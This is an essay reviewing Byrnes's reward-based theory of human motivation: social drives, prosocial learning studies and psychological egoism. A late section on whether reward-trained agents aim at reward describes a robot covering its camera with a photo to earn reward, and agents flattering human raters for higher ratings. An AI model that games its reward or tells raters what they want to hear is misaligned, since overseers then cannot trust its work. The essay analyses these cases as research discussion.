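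The agent received no reward in training, and it couldn't act, so none of its behaviour had good or bad results. Its training wasn't RL in either the narrow or the broad sense. If people acquire motives in this way, Byrnes is wrong. The teenager who comes to want a career in medicine because everyone around her has one might be a human example, with her family's dinner conversation in place of the forces.

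But people expect many things they don't want. A woman with chronic back pain expects it every morning and does nothing to bring it about. A defender of active inference could say that evolution gave her a deeper expectation of a body without pain. Friston and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that an agent avoiding surprise should sit in a dark room forever. They say the agent would eventually become dehydrated or short of sugar, and those states are surprising. But they are surprising only if the agent expects to be fed and watered, and an animal that was always hungry could not learn to expect that from observation. Some expectations must therefore be innate, and they serve the same function as Byrnes's innate drives.

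*Allostasis* is the theory that the brain regulates the body by anticipating its needs and meeting them before they arise, as when the heart speeds up before a race. Sennesh and colleagues propose studying it with control theory, and suggest that sensing the body's condition gives the brain a measure of how well its regulation is working. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) extends the idea by suggesting that motivation may come from tracking how these bodily signals change over time. Allostasis and active inference fit together well, since both involve acting on predictions. But *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* cautions that claiming they are formally the same requires specifying the brain's model, its prediction errors and how much confidence it places in them.

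### Different predictions or different notation

Some of the disagreement is only about notation. Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive becomes surprise if we assume that the probability of a bodily state falls exponentially as its drive rises. A state with a drive of 3 is then about 20 times less probable than the set point, so an agent that avoids improbable states also reduces its drive. *What is value* shows more generally how prior beliefs can replace cost functions. *Decision, Inference, and Information* proves that, under certain assumptions, active inference makes exactly the same choices as a form of RL that rewards an agent for varying its choices. Friston's car appears again in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, with a cost function chosen by its designers.

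Whether a system has a set point can also depend on how we describe it. The brain's best-studied hunger cells respond to a hormone from an empty stomach and to opposing hormones from a full gut and from fat, and Byrnes doubts that they compare anything with a target. In July 2026, he pointed readers to the literature on *settling points*, where a variable comes to rest because opposing influences balance, like the water level in a leaky bucket under a running tap. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can be rewritten with a drive that is lowest at the settling point. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that typical feedback mechanisms don't keep their variables constant, though engineers and biologists often describe them that way.

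The accounts also predict different behaviour. Suppose a lever gives a rat 1 gram of food per press, then suddenly only an eighth of a gram. A simple controller that acts whenever energy falls below its set point would switch straight to a faster steady rate of pressing. Keramati and Gutkin's agent still expects a full gram, so it waits as long as usual, gets too little, and presses in a quick burst to catch up before settling down. They also predict that an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when a signal warns of cold, whereas they say that allostasis, as its founders described it, allows only reflexes such as shivering before the cold arrives.

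Votes and a single value also differ when everything weakens together. If the brain merely scaled down one common value, a person's choices wouldn't change. SlimeMoldTimeMold suggest that some depression reduces every governor's votes, which could stop her from acting. If showering normally beats breakfast by 70 votes to 50, and an action needs a lead of 10, then cutting all votes to a quarter leaves 17.5 against 12.5, and she does neither. She could still act if only one option were attractive. Byrnes thinks that in depression every thought has negative value, so on his view she would stay in bed even then.

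The evidence so far favours a mixed account, in which controllers supply some of the rewards that train voluntary action and also act through reflexes and attention. This account fits the water experiment and the watermelon case better than direct voting does, and it counts as RL in the broad sense wherever reward does the training. Pure active inference, in which motives are learned by watching alone, remains the most serious challenge to Byrnes's view, but results from a simulated car can't show that people learn this way.

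The control account fits hunger much better than it fits many other motives. Byrnes observes that angry people tend to look for more reasons to be angry, which is the opposite of reducing an error. The bloggers admit that curiosity is an exception, since satisfying it often makes it stronger. Byrnes also objects that it explains nothing to say that someone enjoying a view is correcting a shortage of beautiful views, and critics make the same complaint about his rewards. Keramati and Gutkin more cautiously limit their theory to rewards with a matching regulatory system in the body, and they leave social rewards as a problem for the future.

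## Social drives described as reward signals

Keramati and Gutkin could leave social rewards for later because their theory covers only needs that the body regulates. Because Byrnes holds that compassion and the wish to be liked also come from innate drives, he has to explain how the hypothalamus and brainstem, which can't interpret language, could produce a reward when a woman reads a text message saying that her friend's operation went well.

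A message about a person's friend and one about her rival may produce similar patterns of brain activity, yet she reacts to them very differently. Explaining this difference is a case of the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of linking concepts learned from experience to innate reactions. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a circuit that could produce the difference. He is sure of its first two steps and less sure of the later ones, and he calls his account of particular social instincts "oversimplified at best".

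### From a face to a reward

The circuit starts with innate detectors of other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have such detectors, because they have inborn ways of mating with, fighting and caring for their own kind. The detectors are crude, so a doll might set them off. When one fires, it switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person".

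A learned predictor, one of Byrnes's Thought Assessors, comes to trigger that signal by itself, so a text message about the friend is enough even when she isn't in the room.

Next, the woman's brain works out how her friend feels. Her sense of her own feelings normally depends on signals from her body. Byrnes proposes that the person signal draws her attention away from her body for a fraction of a second, so her model of feelings settles on whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about her friend. If the friend is grimacing, the concept of pain becomes active. A second predictor, which learned from the woman's own pains and pleasures, responds as if the pain were hers. But because the person signal is on, the steering part registers the pain as her friend's.

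The brain needs separate predictors for the woman's own feelings and other people's. If she has a tyrannical boss who is always relaxed, one predictor learns that meeting the boss is stressful for her, while the other indicates that the boss is calm. On this account, social drives can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. The steering part has innate signals for pain and pleasure but none for saxophones, so it could not use the information that someone is looking at one.

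Finally, the circuit turns the other person's feeling into a reward or punishment. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but we can approximate it as a multiplication:

social reward = liking × importance × how the other person seems to feel

Suppose a woman's reward from someone else's feeling is her liking for that person, times the person's importance to her, times the value of the feeling. Liking runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and a bad headache counts as −6. If a neighbour she likes has an importance of 0.5, his headache gives her 1 × 0.5 × −6 = −3, a punishment. The same headache in an equally important enemy gives her +3. If she likes her new boss as much as her neighbour but has three times as much at stake with him, his importance is 1.5 and his headache gives her −9. Byrnes thinks the brain measures importance by the jolt of bodily arousal that comes with noticing someone.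 Liking could rise for many reasons, including that the person brings her food.

As far as Byrnes knows, the cells that would represent liking are "not yet known to science". To find the cells that carry the person signal, he suggests locating the brainstem's face detector, then studying the cells it connects to, one group at a time. He still calls the third version of his paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a sketch.

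Byrnes also cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. This shows that rats' willingness to help depends on something like liking, but not that they model each other's feelings. He suggests that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

### Why the learned predictor comes before the reward

Byrnes uses a spider to explain why the predictor has to feed into the reward function. Suppose an innate detector issues a punishment of −10 whenever a large spider is in view. If a man watches one run under his bed, it is still dangerous, but the genome can't build a detector for spiders under beds.

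If only the detector can trigger punishment, his reward is now 0. His value function may still output −10, because a hidden spider resembles a visible one. But each time he thinks of the hidden spider and no punishment comes, the estimate moves towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes from −10 to −9, then −8.1, and is about −1.2 after 20 such occasions. He would learn that hidden spiders are fine, and that closing his eyes is a good way to deal with visible ones.

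In Byrnes's design, a predictor that learned from visible spiders also fires at the thought of a hidden one. The steering part responds to this prediction with a real punishment, so the value function's estimate stays low and the fear lasts.

Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while the man is attending to what he sees. When he imagines or remembers a spider, the predictor still fires but its learning rate is zero, so it doesn't also unlearn its response to the hidden spider when no spider appears. Byrnes lists several ways the brain might do this and doesn't know which is right.

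The same reasoning applies to a friend who is ill in another city. If only her face or voice could trigger punishment, worry about her would fade like the fear of the hidden spider. This argument assumes that the brain keeps correcting its values throughout life, which is reasonable because Jeong and colleagues' mice stopped responding to a tone when sugar no longer followed it. But it follows only that lasting concern for an absent friend needs some continuing source of reward, and her phone calls might be enough.

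### One circuit and four kinds of reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires into four groups, based on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or idol** | *Sympathy Reward*: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval Reward*: it feels good when they are pleased with oneself and bad when they are displeased |
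| **Enemy** | *Schadenfreude Reward*: their suffering feels good and their pleasure feels bad | *Provocation Reward*: it feels good to upset them, which encourages picking fights |

Byrnes explains Approval Reward by timing, since nothing in the circuit detects whether another person is thinking about us. The innate detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us, or says "hey". At those moments, the other person is almost always thinking about us, so if they also look pleased, they are probably pleased with us. After thousands of these experiences, a child learns to want people to be pleased with her, although her genome only made their pleasure rewarding.

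Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but admits there could just as well have been "two or three or seven". A single circuit might also seem to imply that the most compassionate people are the keenest to be liked. Byrnes doesn't find this in everyday life, and he explains that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely notices a voice across the room but reacts to eye contact will mostly learn to seek approval. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming, as many autistic people do, will avoid it and may learn more compassion than desire for approval. This explanation is plausible, but it makes a single circuit compatible with almost any mixture of the two motives.

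Byrnes is still changing the theory. He once thought people want approval from those they admire, and now thinks they want it from anyone who feels important to them. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

If Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering a punishment, a person can escape it by helping her, but also by looking away, deciding that she doesn't matter, or persuading himself that she is fine. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park, where a visitor may pick up one piece but will probably go somewhere else if rubbish covers the ground. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, and that people like to think of themselves as compassionate because others would admire them for it.

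Approval Reward could also explain why people who relieve someone's suffering often feel better than they did before they knew about it. Sympathy Reward alone would only return them to how they felt before, say from −3 to 0. The two can also conflict. Sympathy Reward encourages slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, while Approval Reward discourages it because she would be furious.

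### Pride, and following norms when nobody is watching

Since a thought can trigger reward in this system, people can get reward from just imagining approval. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that a boy whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward from putting on a pair and imagining what they would say. Byrnes equates this feeling with pride. He guesses that a typical person might turn to such thoughts 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

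He uses the same idea to explain why some desires feel more like one's own than others. A woman who enjoys both reading and solitary walks, and whose friends admire reading, will tend to see the reader as her true self and the wish to walk as restlessness. If her friends admired walking instead, she would identify as a walker and see her love of books as a weakness. On this account, the hunger striker feels that the wish for freedom is his deepest self because of how he would look to people he respects.

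Sznycer et al. (2017) found good evidence across 16 nations that the pride people expect to feel about an act matches how much their local community would value it. They believe pride evolved to guide people towards acts that others will respect. But people could learn to predict approval without any innate reward for it, so the match doesn't explain why approval matters to them in the first place.

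Approval Reward would also make people follow norms, mainly those of people who matter to them. Byrnes's example is that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. He can use this to explain the case of the teenager who wants a career in medicine because everyone around her does. If he is right, she should copy the doctors she looks up to much more than equally familiar adults she finds dull. If she copied both equally, simple imitation would be the better explanation.

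Suppose Alice could read her friend Bob's diary and be certain that he would never find out. On Byrnes's account, the idea would still feel bad to her, because it resembles occasions when someone caught her doing something wrong. Similarly, a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside would feel nervous even if he knew that it couldn't get out.

Byrnes is less sure that this would last if Alice could never be caught, and he argues both sides in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). The pessimistic argument is that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. If getting caught became unthinkable, the shame might go too. The optimistic argument is that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. The cartoon character is the better example, because many Christians believe that Jesus really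 is watching.

A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward can explain why people punish rule-breakers once everyone sees punishment as a sign of good values, but not how the custom began. Byrnes replied that it could begin with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each makes the other's evening worse, so each starts to treat the other as an enemy and gets angry. People learn that anger at an act signals dislike of it, and they can then win approval by getting angry at the right things. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, since Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how the brain comes to treat a friend as an enemy during a conflict.

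### Experiments on learning to benefit others

In 2016, Lockwood, Apps and colleagues tested whether people learn to help others in the way they learn to help themselves (*Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*). They scanned participants' brains during a task in which participants learned which symbols were likely to win rewards for themselves, for another person or for nobody. Participants learned to win rewards for others, but more slowly than for themselves. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small region low in the front of the brain, tracked prediction errors only when the rewards were for someone else. More empathic participants learned faster when the rewards were for others.

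Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, used the same task to test whether a larger region, which includes the subgenual area, is necessary for this learning. They compared 28 people with damage there, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 with no brain damage. On each trial, participants chose between two symbols, one of which gave 100 points 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each person made 48 choices for themselves, 48 for another player and 48 for nobody. The participant and the other player waved at each other in gloves, without speaking or seeing each other's faces, and the researchers told participants that the other player didn't know a bonus was possible. Participants therefore had little reason to hope for thanks or a favour in return.

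Patients with damage to the region chose less accurately for the other player, relative to their choices for nobody, than both control groups did. They also learned less from unexpected wins for the other player. Damage to the subgenual area was specifically linked to worse learning for others. These results show that the region contributes to the learning, whereas a brain scan would show only that it is active at the same time.

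But these patients did not report significantly less empathy than the other groups, so learning how to help someone may be separate from caring about them. Research on monkeys also suggests this. *Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O’Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses an experiment in which monkeys without that brain region couldn't learn new ways to benefit others but kept using the ones they already knew.

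The link with empathy is modest and not entirely consistent. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* reports a correlation of 0.30 between performance for others and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel. That corresponds to about 9% of the variation between people. But more empathic participants had lower learning rates for others (a correlation of −0.26), whereas Lockwood and colleagues found that more empathic people learned faster for others.

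A lower learning rate can be an advantage when rewards depend partly on luck. Suppose someone has correctly learned that a symbol gives a reward 75% of the time, and then it gives none on one trial. With a learning rate of 0.8, her estimate falls to 0.15, and she may switch to the worse symbol. With a learning rate of 0.1, it falls only to 0.675. So empathy might help people learn better for others without making them learn faster.

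People seem to plan less when choosing for others. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) reports that participants updated their estimates more slowly when choosing for others and relied less on a model of the task. The difference was smaller in more prosocial people. It may also depend on the stakes, since other researchers have found that people are particularly good at learning to protect someone else from harm.

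In *Prosocial learning*, by Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues (2023), the other person was present and evaluated the participant's performance, so participants could have been working for approval. In *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) randomly assigned 102 people to learn with or without an observer. The effect of being watched depended on how prosocial they already were. Kim, Kim and Kim also cite earlier studies in which intrinsically prosocial people made the same choices whether or not anyone was watching. Those findings fit Byrnes's separation of sympathy from approval, but people who care about approval might also imagine an observer when they are alone.

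These experiments show that people use something like narrow RL to learn *how* to benefit others, but they provide little evidence about why people want to. The researchers told participants that points were good, and people can learn to win points even when nobody benefits, so some of the learning for others may be a result of following instructions. The participants also had years of social experience. The brain regions in question are in the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the learning part of the brain, while the circuit he proposes would be in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These results would therefore stand even if his proposal were entirely wrong.

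### Empathy without a special circuit

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit because it follows from the way brains learn to predict reward. For example, a woman who has burned her hand has learned that burned hands are bad. Her concept of her friend's burned hand overlaps with her concept of her own, so some of the badness carries over. Byrnes's reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, quotes Millidge as saying that feeling others' emotions as one's own didn't have to evolve for its social benefits.

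Byrnes objects that brains easily learn to tell similar things apart. Tofu and feta look alike, but plenty of people love one and dislike the other. The friend's burn doesn't hurt the woman, so her brain should learn that other people's burns are harmless to her, just as it would learn that hidden spiders are fine. This is a good objection to the claim that overlap fully explains lasting compassion. Overlap also doesn't easily explain schadenfreude, because it predicts a weaker version of the other person's feeling rather than the opposite one. But Byrnes needs overlap too, since his circuit detects other people's feelings using a predictor that learned from one's own. He and Millidge mostly disagree about whether something innate must keep the overlap in place and turn it into a motive.

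Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* starts from the fact that people constantly simulate each other. Two people can carry a table across a room without discussing who takes which end, because each can predict what the other would prefer. Sotala proposes that caring about someone requires only one addition to this ability, a reward when the simulated person gets what they want. For example, he has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he is happy when a friend who collects them gets a new one.

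This is simpler than Byrnes's circuit, and it explains why we often respect wishes that we don't share. Sotala acknowledges some difficulties. People may simulate each other well partly because their brains are alike, and people sometimes override a young child's preferences for reasons that vary between cultures. The hypothesis also leaves the symbol grounding problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain how an innate reward system could detect that a simulated person has what they want.

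A third possibility is that people learn to be kind because kindness brings them rewards. A toddler who shares gets smiles, but also food, comfort and help. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. This is consistent with either an innate liking for approval or one that children acquire because approval tends to come with things like food.

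Byrnes replies that if kindness were only a good strategy that everyone discovers, people from the same culture should be about equally kind. Since they aren't, he suspects that their innate drives differ. This is weak evidence, because people in the same culture can have very different parents, friends and luck. He also argues that people want something only if it regularly comes just before an innate reward, or if they are consciously using it to get something else. Few people who enjoy a compliment are consciously using it to get something else, such as food. But this argument relies on his own theory of how the brain assigns credit for rewards, which his critics needn't accept.

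*The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that people's ratings of their own empathy for someone in pain shifted after they observed others who showed a lot of empathy or very little. Activity also changed in a brain region that responds to other people's pain. The learning depended on observational prediction errors, which reflect the difference between the reactions participants expected from the people they observed and the reactions they saw.

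Despite the title, this may not be RL in the broad sense. The observed reaction shows the learner what the answer was, much as the next word does for a language model in pretraining. If people can come to care more about others just by watching how someone else reacts, some compassion doesn't come from reward. Byrnes could reply that fitting in was itself rewarding. An experimenter could test this by having participants watch people they admire and people they dislike. If both groups changed participants' empathy equally, his reply would look weak.

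The other rival explanations are stronger objections to Byrnes's circuit than to his thesis that all human desires come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. Millidge traces compassion back to one's own pain, Sotala adds another innate reward, and kindness learned because it brings food and comfort still depends on innate rewards for food and comfort.

### What would separate the explanations

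If researchers found the cells that Byrnes predicts, they could silence them in young animals. If he is right, these animals should still feel hunger and pain and still predict what their companions will do, but they should never come to care how their companions feel. If they grew up to help their companions as much as other animals do, his proposed circuit would be wrong, and overlap or ordinary social learning would be a more likely explanation.

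To test whether kindness is learned because it leads to other rewards, researchers could raise animals so that their companions' contentment never predicts food, warmth or safety. If the animals still worked to make their companions content, something other than those rewards would have to motivate them. If they didn't, a dedicated social drive would seem unnecessary. Researchers would also need to check that the animals kept helping when their companions made no sound, to rule out the possibility that they helped only to hear the sounds content companions make.

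Sotala and Byrnes disagree about cases where someone's wishes can be violated without affecting their feelings. Suppose a dying man asks his sister to burn his letters. He will never know whether she did, so keeping them can't hurt him. Sotala's hypothesis predicts that she would still have a motive to burn them. Sympathy Reward would give her little or none, but Approval Reward could, because she can imagine his disappointment. The best test would therefore be to study people who have strong sympathy but care very little about approval. Byrnes should expect them to ignore such requests more often than other people do, while Sotala should not.

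Sociopathy is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Byrnes thinks its root cause is low bodily arousal, which would shrink every reward from the circuit but leave hunger and most other drives at normal strength. In the multiplication above, an importance close to zero makes every social reward close to zero. But a child with low arousal might also learn less from scolding and praise, so the social learning account predicts much the same adult. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to find children who react normally to scolding and praise but get no reward signal from other people's feelings, and follow them as they grow up.

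## Does a motive trained by reward aim at reward?

Suppose researchers found Byrnes's circuit and showed that a woman's concern for her sick friend had grown out of thousands of small rewards. Many people would conclude that she had never really cared about her friend and had been after the rewards all along. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Reward shapes all of a person's motives.
2. Therefore, what people ultimately seek is reward.
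3. Reward is something that happens inside the person who receives it.
4. Therefore, nobody ultimately wants anything for another person's sake.

The conclusion is a form of *psychological egoism*, the view that people ultimately act only for their own benefit. *Psychological Egoism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning building. An egoist must say that Pam wanted something for herself, such as feeling like a hero or avoiding blame, even if she didn't know it.

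Byrnes accepts something close to the claim that reward shapes all motives, but he doesn't think it follows that people seek reward. An egoist who draws that conclusion needs a further argument for it.

### Motives that would die without reward

In *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964), the philosopher Michael Slote argued that egoism may have a basis in the facts of human psychology. He drew on behaviourist learning theorists such as Hull and Skinner, who held that people start life with a few "selfish" drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and acquire all their other motives through reinforcement. They also denied that the acquired motives have *functional autonomy*, the ability to persist without support from the original drives.

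Suppose a boy starts visiting his grandmother because she gives him biscuits. At thirty he still visits her, though she stopped baking years ago. If his motive has functional autonomy, it can persist without the biscuits or any substitute for them. Otherwise, he will gradually stop going unless the visits still satisfy a basic drive. This is a better argument than the bare one above, because a motive that disappears whenever the reward stops looks a lot like a desire for the reward.

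But a desire can depend on something without being a desire for it. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes two views that philosophers had treated as one. According to *inferential hedonism*, people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. According to *reinforcement hedonism*, people can want anything for its own sake, but the desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure.

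On the inferential view, the woman wants her friend to recover because she expects to enjoy it. On the reinforcement view, she just wants her friend to recover, and the desire lasts because good news about her friend, or the thought of it, pleases her. If reinforcement hedonism is true, Slote is right about nearly everything, since the woman's concern would soon disappear if it never pleased her in any way. But egoism still doesn't follow. She would also stop wanting her friend to recover if she ran out of oxygen, and that doesn't show that her concern is really a desire for oxygen.

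Garson's view can also explain desires that people never satisfy. A monk's desire for sex can last all his life because he enjoys imagining it. Revenge is an even better example, because a man may enjoy imagining it while knowing that he probably wouldn't enjoy carrying it out, which is hard for inferential hedonism to explain. But Garson admits that nobody seems to have documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it at all.

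Byrnes's thesis is close to reinforcement hedonism, but it concerns a training signal, which may or may not be pleasant. Garson accepts that reinforcement hedonism would be undermined if dopamine caused pleasure and learning separately, because pleasure would then not be what sustains desires. That finding would not undermine Byrnes's thesis.

### The ocean liner and the pigs

The reply to egoism is much older than the neuroscience. In *Psychological Egoism*, Feinberg (1978) argued that whether a motive is selfish depends on its aim, not its origin. In an example he borrowed from William James, an ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage. Similarly, people may feel satisfied whenever they get what they want, even if satisfaction isn't what they wanted.

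Feinberg applied this to a possibly untrue story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was on a coach, telling a fellow passenger that all good deeds are selfish, when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in mud. He stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out, and explained that he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg argued that Lincoln could not have gained peace of mind from saving the piglets unless he already cared about them.

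This doesn't follow. Aspirin relieves a headache whether or not anyone cares about aspirin, and the sow's cries might have bothered Lincoln in the same way. On Byrnes's account, Sympathy Reward could have been negative when Lincoln thought about the sow, even if he had no prior wish for her to be happy. A better test would be to offer him a pill that made him forget the pigs. If he only wanted peace of mind, he should take it. Refusing the pill and helping the pigs would show that he wanted something for them.

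Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson made an evolutionary argument that relies on a similar difference. According to Garson, who finds it convincing, they compared two ways natural selection could have made parents look after their children. It could have made parents want their children to do well, or it could have made them want only pleasure and made childcare pleasant. They argued that the first kind of parent would be more reliable and take no more resources to build. For example, a parent who wanted only pleasure might take the forgetting pill when the baby cried. The argument makes altruism more likely, but evolution often produces unreliable designs.

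Feinberg also pointed out that hatred is no more selfish than kindness. People ruin themselves to hurt their enemies, and he credited Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, with noticing this first and regretting that people aren't more selfish. Byrnes's Schadenfreude Reward might explain where this hatred comes from. Even so, a man who spends his life savings on a lawsuit to bankrupt his brother wants his brother to be bankrupt. His motive is a problem for egoists even though it isn't altruistic.

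An egoist could argue that people constantly deceive themselves about their motives. For example, a donor who believes he cares about the poor may really want gratitude. Feinberg accepted that this argument contains no logical mistake, and objected only that nobody had produced enough evidence to extend it to everyone.

### Desire as whatever drives learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder connects desire to reward even more closely, but in a way that doesn't support egoism. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his *reward theory of desire* as the view that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

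In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) retells an example from Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly. Juan, who is new to dancing, steps back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, Juan wanted the smile, or something it stood for, such as his partner's approval.

On this theory people do seek rewards, but only because "reward" means whatever their brains treat in this way. If news of a friend's recovery sets off Juan's learning signal, the reward is the recovery, which happens to the friend. Dopamine is released in Juan's brain, but he wasn't trying to get dopamine, so it is false that reward is something inside the person who receives it.

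A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises him for blurring two meanings of "reward". Psychologists mean a cause of a certain kind of learning, while most people mean something a person earns or consciously works for. The reviewer also objects that Schroeder's theory treats a hungry child's desire for a bread roll as merely a means to keeping her blood sugar and other bodily quantities near their set points, when surely she wants the roll. This is a good objection, and it resembles the one to egoism, because in both cases a theorist confuses what a desire does for the body with what the person wants.

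Carolyn Morillo, another philosopher, drew a different conclusion from the same neuroscience. She argued that the release of dopamine simply is pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rats without working dopamine reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system. If dopamine isn't pleasure, a signal can train people's motives without being a feeling they might seek.

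Pober also links desire to the reward system, but to the reward people's brains expect rather than the reward they receive. Marge, for example, is disgusted by the thought of frog legs until she politely tries some at a dinner party and loves them. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was already set up to find them rewarding. On Pober's version, she started wanting them when her brain learned to expect reward from them. In RL terms, Pober places desire in the value function, roughly as Byrnes does.

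The change matters for how we judge addicts, whose brains consistently expect more reward from a drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder think this error doesn't change what addicts desire, and that addicts are therefore less responsible for taking the drug. But if Pober is right, the error is part of the desire.

### Agents that might seek reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues for a similar separation in machines. He claims that deep RL agents (neural networks that learn by RL in the narrow sense) will not come to value their reward signal above everything else. If programmers reward a robot for picking up trash, the reward strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as those for recognising trash and going after it. The robot could end up wanting to put trash away without having any concept of reward.

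Turner was mainly discussing model-free methods, and critics reply that a system that plans may be different. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for every minute in which its camera shows a clean floor. It could tidy the room, or it could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. What it does depends on how it chooses:

- A model-free robot that has never covered its lens has no tendency to do so, because no reward has ever strengthened that action.
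- A robot that predicts what its camera will show and adds up the rewards will find that the photograph earns 60 an hour. If children keep dropping things on the floor, tidying might earn only 40. It will cover the lens as soon as it thinks of the idea.
- A robot that plans but judges the results with a learned value function could do either. If it has learned to value tidy rooms, it will tidy, and if it has learned to value clean pictures, it will cover the lens.

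Turner accepts that some planners do maximise reward. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AlphaZero is closer to the last robot, because it looks ahead but uses learned estimates to judge most of the positions it reaches.

Even a robot that doesn't plan could learn to care about reward if, during training, doing the task well often fails to earn the most reward. For example, when people rate an agent's work, the agent can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what they will like than by just doing the work well. Byrnes therefore prefers to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. This seems right, since an agent trained by reward may come to want the task, the reward or both, depending on the algorithm and on what the agent experienced.

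Feinberg noticed the same problem with children. He thought parents probably can't teach morality without rewards and punishments. But a child who comes to believe that those are the only reasons to behave well has no reason to do so when nobody will find out. Another child with the same parents might come to care about honesty, so we can't tell from the rewards alone which motive a child has learned.

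### Refusing the drug

For people, an addictive drug is a bit like the photograph over the lens. Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would rate the drug highly if they took it, but they choose using their learned value function, which rates the plan of taking it as bad.

Some people even change the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to agree with their value function.

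An egoist could reply that refusing the drug is just a way to get more reward in the long run. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 10 now and a punishment of 2 at each of the next 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the punishments add up to about −15.8, so taking the drug is worth about −5.8. An agent that cared only about total reward would refuse it. It might also take disulfiram if it expected to give in to temptation later. Refusing the drug therefore shows that people can resist an immediate reward, but not that they aim at something other than reward.

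A drug with no drawbacks would be a better test. Suppose a pill gave a man the largest possible reward every second for the rest of a long life, but he would never think about his children again. An agent that aimed to maximize its total reward would take it. Many parents would refuse, and Byrnes can explain why. Their plans depend on values they learned without the pill, and by those values a life without their children is terrible. They can also foresee that the pill would change what they want, so they have a reason never to try it, and the reward never retrains them. What people say about imaginary pills is weak evidence of what they would do, but people who avoid real drugs partly to protect what they care about seem to reason this way.

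Neither this nor the fact that people feel torn between temptations and long-term goals counts against the claim that reward produced their values. In *When will's wont wants wanting*, Dayan (2021) discusses such conflicts using ideas from RL, including the distinction between wanting and liking, and that between model-based and model-free control.

### Becoming a doctor

Byrnes considers an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and takes a chemistry class as a first step. Nobody is born with a drive to become a doctor, and discounted reward seems unable to explain hers. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward 15 years away is worth about a trillionth of a trillionth of its full value. The daily factor would have to be about 0.99987 for the reward to keep even half its value. She has also never been a doctor, so no past reward can have taught her directly what it is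 like.

Byrnes thinks that something must be rewarding her now, and that this is almost always Approval Reward. She tells people about her plan, or imagines telling them, and feels proud. He gives the same explanation for someone who saves for three months to buy a car. As evidence, he mentions *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. When people first hear of it, he says, they often assume the donor is lying and really wants the money and status. He thinks it has become more common because a community now admires it.

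That pattern fits Byrnes's account, but a community also supplies information and friends. The most useful cases would be people who spend years on a goal that everyone they admire would despise. Byrnes could say that people like this imagine some future admirer, but he would need evidence that they do.

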